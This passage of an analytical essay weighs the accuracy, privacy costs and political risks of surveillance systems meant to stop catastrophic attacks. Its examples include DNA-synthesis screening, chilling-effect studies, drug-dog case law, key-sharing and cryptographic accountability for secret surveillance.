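| Dangerous text | Anthropic's classifiers | Biologists and students | Innocent-looking questions, and chatbots without such filters |
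| Any plot at all | Total Information Awareness and Drexler's design | Anyone whose life looks suspicious | Plots that leave few records |

Judged only by false alarms, Apple's plan would rank above the search of phone records, because it required about 30 matches before flagging an account, which made a wrong flag extremely unlikely. Searching for links to a crime still has an advantage, because it starts from evidence that something has happened.

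The warhead checks belong near the top of the table because they compare an object with a reference. But they are meant to detect cheating by governments and would not help find a lone attacker.

Only the systems in the last row are meant to cover Bostrom's general case of an unforeseen weapon, and they are also the ones whose realistic error rates nobody has measured.

### Chokepoints

A physical chokepoint is a step that an attacker has to go through and most people never do. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people order synthetic DNA and 100 of them are attackers. The detector from the first example would flag 99 attackers and 1,000 innocent people, or about ten innocent people for each attacker, compared with 1,010 in that example. The detector is no more accurate than before, but the ratio improves because the screening leaves out nearly everyone on Earth.

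A good chokepoint also makes the target harder to disguise. A plotter can hide by behaving normally at work, but he can change only so much of a virus's genetic sequence before the virus stops working. That helps explain why SecureDNA's 2024 test found no random false alarms.

Testing is also easier. A red team can order listed sequences from many suppliers and count how many arrive, whereas nobody can gather a large sample of real terrorists to test a surveillance system. If the detector flags a legitimate order, the supplier can hold it and call the customer, which does much less harm than arresting an innocent person.

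The drawback of screening against a list is that somebody must know what to put on it. A screener that catches 99 percent of listed hazards would stop only 49.5 percent of attackers if half used unlisted ones. Looser matching can catch variants of known hazards, but it does little to detect a weapon that works in an entirely different way.

Bostrom describes how governments might have time to respond to a new weapon. It might at first require special equipment and skills, so for several years only people in a particular kind of laboratory could make it. Screening those people more closely could reduce the danger while governments prepared other defenses. The "easy nukes" case has no such delay or chokepoint.

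### The unmonitored route

Attackers can also avoid a chokepoint. Suppose all 8,000 attackers needed synthetic DNA, and a quarter of them found suppliers that don't screen. The detector would miss all 2,000 of those attackers and, at 99 percent sensitivity, 60 of the other 6,000. Raising its sensitivity to 99.99 percent would stop about 59 more attackers, while getting the remaining suppliers to screen would stop about 1,980.

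A system's market share can overstate the protection it provides. If suppliers that screen make 80 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, they check roughly 80 percent of ordinary orders, but an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them.

Taipale's example of the side roads suggests a partial answer, because an order from an obscure supplier might itself be a clue. But an investigator would first have to learn about the order, and honest customers also use such suppliers when they are cheaper or faster. Monitoring the main route can still delay an attacker or stop a careless one.

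The same problem exists between countries. If the threat were a pandemic weapon, Bostrom would not exempt even a state whose constitution protects privacy, and he thinks making every state comply would require strong global governance.

### What privacy technology changes

Encryption does not change a detector's accuracy. Private set intersection finds the same matches that a clerk would find by comparing both lists, and a classifier makes the same errors inside a secure enclave as outside it. Some other protections, such as Clio's minimum group size, make detection worse.

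Better accuracy improves privacy, as Garfinkel said of the bomb-sniffing dog. Reducing the false positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would spare about 7.2 million innocent people from being investigated.

Structured transparency can also make each false alarm less harmful, which may indirectly help a government catch more attackers. In the example with two independent tests, the second could be a few questions about people whose names the investigator can't see. It would still cover eight million innocent people, but the investigator would learn the names of only about 8,000 of them. If the intrusion were that small, a government could make the first test more sensitive and accept the additional false alarms.

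## Whether the systems avoid the dangers of mass surveillance

Cryptography does a lot to limit prying by officials. An investigator who runs a few queries about people she can't identify does them much less harm than one who reads their messages. But cryptography does much less about the other dangers of mass surveillance. People may censor themselves because they think they are being watched, a government may turn the system against its opponents, and citizens may have no way to refuse.

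### What officials learn

SecureDNA, the encrypted phone search and Apple's plan all do well at avoiding the dangers of mass surveillance, because their operators would learn far less about harmless people than they would from ordinary monitoring.

AI companies avoid the dangers of mass surveillance less well, because most of them can read their users' conversations. Drexler's sealed investigator would reveal very little to humans, but a theft of its data would do more damage than a theft from any of the other systems.

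### Self-censorship after the NSA disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about the agency's surveillance of the internet. Public awareness of the surveillance changed suddenly, though the surveillance had not, so researchers could see how people behave when they learn that someone may be watching.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jon Penney examined traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles on topics such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He took the topics from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

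Penney fitted one straight line to the monthly views before the disclosures and another to those after them:

views in month *t* = β₀ + β₁ × *t* + β₂ × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + β₃ × (months since June 2013) + error.

Here β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is any sudden jump or drop, and β₃ is any change in the trend. With all 48 articles, β₂ was a drop of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May 2013. The trend didn't change significantly.

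However, two wars in Gaza distorted the figures. The article on Hamas normally had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014. Without that article, the sudden drop was 693,617 views, or 24 percent, and views went from growing by 41,421 a month to falling by 26,092 a month.

Leaving out the Hamas article seems reasonable, since its spikes had nothing to do with the NSA, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends on that choice. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) also points out that the data covered only desktop computers, while readers were gradually moving to phones. That could explain part of a slow decline but not a sudden drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the drop look larger than it was. Penney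 compared the articles with other groups of articles, but he had no true control group because online surveillance potentially affects everybody. His study is good evidence that some people avoided lawful reading, but weaker evidence of how many did or for how long.

Other studies suggest the same. An earlier study, mentioned in The Signpost, found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell 5 percent after the disclosures. The Intercept (2016) reports that one in six writers surveyed by the group PEN America had held back content. In an experiment on a representative sample, Festic, Buchi and colleagues found that data surveillance causes self-censorship.

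Surveillance can also discourage its supporters from speaking. Reason (2016) describes an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University on willingness to comment online. Among people who thought most others agreed with them, those who considered government surveillance necessary were less likely to speak up.

Wikipedia's readers had done nothing illegal, and presumably hardly any of them ever heard from the NSA. They changed their behavior because of what they believed about surveillance. A system that ignores almost everyone will therefore prevent self-censorship only if people believe that it ignores them.

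### Whether people relax when only a machine watches

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) tested whether a promise of privacy reduces self-censorship. In November 2023, 5,025 people in Kazakhstan answered an online survey that included politically sensitive questions. Some first read that the government could access information about their online activity, others read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a control group read neither. The warning increased self-censorship by 3.3 percentage points, while the promise of encryption had no detectable effect.

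The warning mostly affected better-informed citizens, those who followed foreign media. Their self-censorship rose by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for everyone else.

Kazakhs had reason to doubt such promises, because in 2019 their government briefly made people install a certificate that it could use to decrypt their internet traffic. A promise might work better in a country with independent courts, but a system meant to stop a pandemic weapon would have to cover countries like Kazakhstan too.

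*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) compared digital surveillance with human informers in an experiment on more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Reading about informers made students trust other people less and see the regime as less legitimate, while reading about digital surveillance reduced trust only slightly and had no significant effect on perceived legitimacy. But reading about either made students less willing to express political opinions or protest, partly because they expected fewer others to join in.

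Surveillance by machine seems to silence people about as well as informers do, while provoking less resistance. A structured transparency system that is less intrusive still might be even easier for a repressive government to introduce.

Experiments on monitoring people at work or during a task have produced conflicting results on whether people prefer to be monitored by a machine. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found in five experiments that people accepted tracking more readily when only software did it. They worried less about being judged and expected to feel freer. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found the reverse in four experiments. In one, 157 students thought up ideas for a theme park on a video call while either a research assistant or a supposed AI monitored them. Both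 monitors told the students to come up with more ideas. Students monitored by the supposed AI performed worse and criticized the monitoring more.

The purpose of the monitoring may explain some of the disagreement. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people expect software to misread unusual behavior and make no allowances. In their largest experiment, with 814 participants, people objected less to the AI when its purpose was to help them improve rather than to evaluate them. Preventive policing is a form of evaluation, and a bad result could lead to a police visit, so the less favorable findings are probably the better guide. Neither team tested a system that reports nothing about almost everyone and alerts a human only in very rare cases.

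What is monitored probably affects self-censorship more than who or what monitors it. SecureDNA might discourage some research on pathogens, but it has no bearing on political speech. Systems that process chats and messages monitor the kind of speech that people self-censor. Penney and the security writer Bruce Schneier argue in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that this chilling effect is the most urgent and lasting harm of AI surveillance.

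Contacting people about false alarms could worsen the chilling effect. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* surveyed internet users about hypothetical situations and found that government surveillance and personally addressed legal notices would deter them most. A chatbot that gives a weaker answer without telling the user should deter people less than a letter from the police.

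### Searches that reveal only guilt

One could reply that nobody has a right to hide a weapon, so a search that reveals only weapons does no harm. American courts have accepted a version of this argument for drug-sniffing dogs.

In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal agents took a traveler's suitcases at a New York airport and had a dog sniff them. The dog reacted to one, which held cocaine. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the agents had kept the luggage too long, but it held that the sniff was not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment. It reasoned that a sniff "discloses only the presence or absence of narcotics" (quoted in a later opinion on Justia).

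The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). While a state trooper wrote Roy Caballes a warning for speeding, a colleague walked a drug-detection dog around the car, and it alerted at the trunk, which contained marijuana. The police had no prior reason to suspect drugs. The justices held, by six votes to two, that the sniff was lawful because it could reveal only something that no one has a right to possess.

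Justice David Souter, dissenting, called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction." A study that Illinois itself had cited found that dogs in artificial tests gave false positives 12.5 to 60 percent of the time. Dogs may also react to traces of cocaine on ordinary banknotes. When a dog alerts wrongly, the police open the trunk and see whatever private things are in it.

If the police checked every car and 1 in 100 contained drugs, a dog that reacted to one in eight clean cars would give far more false alerts than correct ones. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg warned in her dissent that the ruling cleared the way for police to sweep parked cars with dogs without any suspicion.

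In their dissents, Souter reserved judgment on searches for explosives and for chemical or biological weapons, because what is reasonable depends partly on the risk, and Ginsburg thought that bomb dogs were closer to sobriety checkpoints, which the Court allows. They might therefore have accepted a reliable detector for pandemic viruses even though they rejected one for marijuana.

Even a perfect detector could do harm in some cases, because contraband is whatever the law forbids. Illinois has allowed adults to buy marijuana since 2020, but a dog trained to detect it before then would still signal when it smelled the drug. If the police had been able to find every gram from the start, fewer people would have used marijuana, and the public might never have changed its mind about the ban. A legislature could also outlaw a book, and a scanner that found only copies of that book would help enforce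 the ban, even though it revealed only who had broken the law.

The argument also applies to few of the systems. It fits a scanner for known abuse images fairly well, and a DNA screener somewhat less well, since some laboratories may lawfully order listed sequences. It doesn't fit an AI that infers a plot from a rented workshop and used equipment, because both are legal. Location records also reveal lawful activity, and the Supreme Court voted six to three to protect them in *Chatrie*, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

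### Who can refuse

The freedom tag in Bostrom's Panopticon is compulsory for everyone. The subjects of ThinThread and Total Information Awareness would also have had no choice, and neither would the citizens in Drexler's design. SecureDNA, by contrast, affects only people who order DNA. Apple's customers could have avoided having their photos scanned by turning off iCloud Photos, and states join warhead inspections by signing a treaty.

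A right to opt out makes prevention much harder, since attackers have the most reason to use it. It can also put pressure on innocent people who use it. Suppose 1 percent of a country's 50 million adults opt out, including all 50 of its would-be attackers. One in 10,000 of those who opted out would be an attacker, a hundred times the share in the whole population. The police would be tempted to watch all of them, and people who opted out simply because they value their privacy would soon become suspects.

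A better compromise is to limit the obligation to people who engage in a dangerous activity. A law could require screening only for people who order synthetic DNA, just as only drivers need driver's licenses. The obligation couldn't be limited this way for Bostrom's easy bomb, because everyone handles glass and metal.

### Who defines the danger

Redirection is the most serious danger, because a government that can redefine what counts as a threat can use even a perfectly accurate and private system to find its opponents. Limiting a report to a yes or no doesn't prevent this, for the reason given in the one-bit argument.

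| System | What a new operator could look for | What the operator would have to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SecureDNA | Other DNA sequences, such as a competitor's gene | The hazard list |
| Warhead checks | Very little beyond whether two objects match | Equipment that both governments inspect |
| Encrypted phone search | People who attended several protests | The times and places in the request |
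| Apple's 2021 plan | Owners of particular pictures | The list of hashes |
| AI companies' classifiers | People who discuss a forbidden topic | The written rules and the training |
| Drexler's sealed AI | Almost anyone whose records show what the operator wants to find | The instruction |

The phone search would need the least change to be used against protesters. A search for phones that were near three robberies works equally well for three protests. Few phones would appear on all three lists by chance, so almost everyone on the final list would be a committed protester. The agencies could refuse to decrypt that list, but the cryptography itself would not prevent this use.

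Recent events in the United States show that a change of government can weaken limits on data already collected. *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism* (Schneier on Security, September 2025) said that earlier administrations had largely followed the laws on how agencies share and combine their databases, but that the current one no longer seemed to. It cited the Department of Government Efficiency, which took data from federal agencies, and the company Palantir, which combined separate streams of government data into one system. People had been legally required to provide much of this information, for instance to pay their taxes.

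Schneier also argues that mistakes can serve an authoritarian government. People who follow the rules know they are safe if the police arrest only rule-breakers, but occasional arrests of innocent people make everyone afraid. Such a government has no reason to lower its false positive rate, so accuracy protects citizens only while their rulers want to avoid mistakes.

### Keys, public code and expiry dates

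The usual remedy is to divide control. Suppose that changing a system's target takes three of five key-holders, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of giving in to an abusive government. The chance that at least three give in is then

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or less than 1 percent. But if one minister appoints all five, they will probably give in together, and the chance goes back up to about 10 percent. The independence of the key-holders therefore matters more than their number.

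A stricter rule would block more legitimate updates. If all five holders had to agree, the chance of abuse would fall to 1 in 100,000. But if each also had a 10 percent chance of rejecting a legitimate update, at least one would block it 41 percent of the time. That could be disastrous if the update added a newly discovered virus.

The governments in warhead inspections are the most convincing rivals, because each has its own experts and can withdraw. A domestic system might give keys to the opposition, a court and a civil liberties group. Foreign key-holders would be more independent, but few governments would let a rival veto their domestic security policy.

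Publishing a system's code helps outsiders find secret changes and honest mistakes, as happened in the review of SecureDNA. It does little to stop a government from openly changing the system's target. Outsiders also can't learn much from the code about what a large AI model will flag.

Sunset clauses make a law expire unless legislators renew it. The deadline gives the public another chance to object, but a frightened or obedient parliament can keep extending it. Opponents of the EU's temporary permission for companies to scan messages used its deadline to force new votes, but legislators then replaced the permission with a new one.

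Designers could also make the keys expire, so that the system stops unless the holders renew them. A government would then need the holders to keep cooperating, rather than merely not object. This works best if the system also deletes its data, because otherwise the government could process the same records with new software after the keys expired.

### Proofs and public logs

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to hold an agency to a rule that the public can't read. The method combines zero-knowledge proofs with cryptographic commitments. An agency can make a simple commitment by adding a long random number to the text of its rule and publishing a hash of the result. Nobody can work out the rule from the hash, and the agency can't later claim that it chose a different rule.

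Suppose an airport searches every traveler whose risk score exceeds 80, but keeps the formula secret.

1. The agency commits to the formula before the travelers arrive.
2. It commits to the data it uses about each traveler.
3. For each decision, it publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed formula, applied to the committed data, gives that result.
4. If a traveler complains, a judge can open the commitments and read the formula.

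The agency then can't secretly use a harsher formula for one traveler. It could also prove what *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., Balkinization, 2016) calls an invariant, a fact about the system that holds whatever data it receives. For example, it could prove that the formula never uses a traveler's religion.

Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory results, because the causes often lie in society rather than in the code. A formula that ignores religion might still take into account that someone lives in a neighborhood where most people share a religion. Proof that an agency followed the approved rule also can't show that the rule is good. The agency could give the same proof if the rule were to search every member of the opposition.

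*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) applies similar tools to secret surveillance orders from US courts. Judges often seal these orders so that suspects don't find out, and may forbid technology companies to tell the affected users. In the proposed system, the participants publish commitments to their secret documents, along with zero-knowledge arguments that their actions are consistent with the rules. For example, the public could check that a request to a company didn't exceed the judge's order, without learning whose account it concerned. The courts could also publish totals without revealing individual cases. In an announcement by MIT CSAIL (2018), Stephen William Smith, a federal magistrate judge, called the system a proof of concept and said he hoped court administrators would embrace it.

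A log in which companies record surveillance demands and judges record orders could reveal a great deal of routine abuse. If companies recorded 120 demands and judges recorded only 100 orders, someone would have to explain the other 20 demands. But the log needs at least one honest participant who knows about the surveillance. It wouldn't have revealed Stellar Wind if the companies had kept quiet, because President Bush bypassed the court and there would have been no order to log.

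In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park propose cryptographic proofs that secret records obey laws that are themselves secret. This is better than no accountability, but citizens still can't argue for repealing a law they can't read.

### When one government controls every safeguard

None of these remedies would stop a government that controlled all the key-holders, the courts and the legislature. It could use valid keys to change the target, renew every expiring law, and publish correct proofs that its officials had followed a terrible rule. It could also switch off the protections, as the NSA allegedly did with ThinThread's encryption.

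The remedies could still delay such a government and make its actions visible. The government would have to replace or threaten several people, any of whom might warn the public first. If a public log suddenly stopped being updated, that would also be a warning. These effects would help while courts, elections or a free press still worked, but much less afterward.

The limit on what data a system collects is the main safeguard that survives if the system is captured. Even someone with all the keys cannot get ten years of kitchen conversations from a system that never recorded them. A useful test is therefore how much a captured system would add to the powers a dictatorship already has. SecureDNA would add almost nothing, but a sealed investigator would add records on the whole population and software to search them, which might otherwise take years to assemble.

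Demands for wider searches can also start well before a country becomes a dictatorship. Apple cited the risk of such demands as one reason for abandoning its scanner, even though most of its markets still had independent courts.

### What a mathematical breakthrough would expose

The protections could also fail without any political change. Many of them depend on problems that nobody has proved are hard to solve, and in 2026 AI systems made striking progress in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

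A faster general method for logic puzzles doesn't by itself break these systems. Turning the search for a secret key into such a puzzle adds a huge number of variables, which can easily cancel the gain. A method that is much faster in theory can also still take far too long in practice. For decades, cryptographers have known methods that take less than exponential time to recover exponents in the remainder arithmetic of the earlier examples, and they have responded by using longer numbers.

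A practical way to recover those exponents would be much more serious. In the simplified SecureDNA design, someone at the database who knew one listed hazard and its finished hash could work out the key, then test guesses against customers' orders. Apple's secret key and the encrypted phone records would be vulnerable too. A large enough quantum computer could also recover the exponents.

Some of the methods don't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. If a scheme needs three points on a curve to recover a key, two points fit every possible key, so no advance in mathematics could reveal the key from them. The three hospitals' random shares and the random preloads in the bubble detectors are equally safe. Encrypted records kept for many years are at the greatest risk, because an attacker can copy them now and wait for a better way to break the encryption. Using longer keys later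 can protect new records but won't help with copies already stolen.

### Citizens who watch the watchers

The science-fiction writer David Brin offers a different answer in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He expects cameras to spread whatever the law says, so he thinks the important question is who can see the pictures. He imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can watch. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those at police headquarters.

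Brin's second city has an advantage over cryptography because people can see for themselves what officials are doing, without having to trust a mathematical proof or a committee of key-holders. Video of police violence has often started investigations that an official report would not have.

But equal access doesn't give people equal power. Officers can arrest people over what they see, while citizens can only complain or publish it. Brin's proposal also doesn't protect people who mainly fear their neighbors, such as a gay teenager in an intolerant town. If people hold back because they fear human judgment, as Raveendhran and Fast's results suggest, having a million possible viewers could make them hold back much more. An attacker might also learn what to do from a virus laboratory's public feed.

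Transparency works better if it applies only to the people in charge. A country could keep citizens' records private while publishing the key-holders' votes, the number of searches and the results of outside tests. This would avoid most of the harms of watching everyone. Officials would have less privacy, but they accept that in return for power over others.

### Surveillance that creates enemies

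Some critics think the danger of totalitarianism outweighs the threat that surveillance is meant to prevent. A government with total surveillance could stay in power even if it failed to prevent pandemics, and its citizens would have trouble replacing it.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković also suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, the people Bostrom fears, so more surveillance could increase the number of attackers even if the government meant well. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. His proposals, which he presents as additions to Bostrom's policies rather than a refutation, include working against totalitarian movements and mapping possible technologies so that governments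 can find the dangerous ones in advance.

A novel is weak evidence of how real attackers think, though the mechanism is plausible. The effect would have to be very large to make an effective system counterproductive by this measure alone. If monitoring stopped 90 percent of attackers, it would have to increase their number tenfold for as many to get through as without it. A system that stopped only 20 percent would make things worse if it increased their number by more than a quarter.

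The possibility of lasting tyranny is harder to weigh. Suppose a system would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10 percent to 5 percent but raise the chance of a permanent world dictatorship by 5 percentage points. Someone who considered the two outcomes equally bad would have no reason to build it. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, the system would add the risk of dictatorship for little benefit. The benefit of a narrow system such as SecureDNA easily outweighs any such risk. Whether the same is true of a sealed investigator with access to everyone's records depends on the probabilities of devastation and dictatorship, which nobody knows how to estimate.
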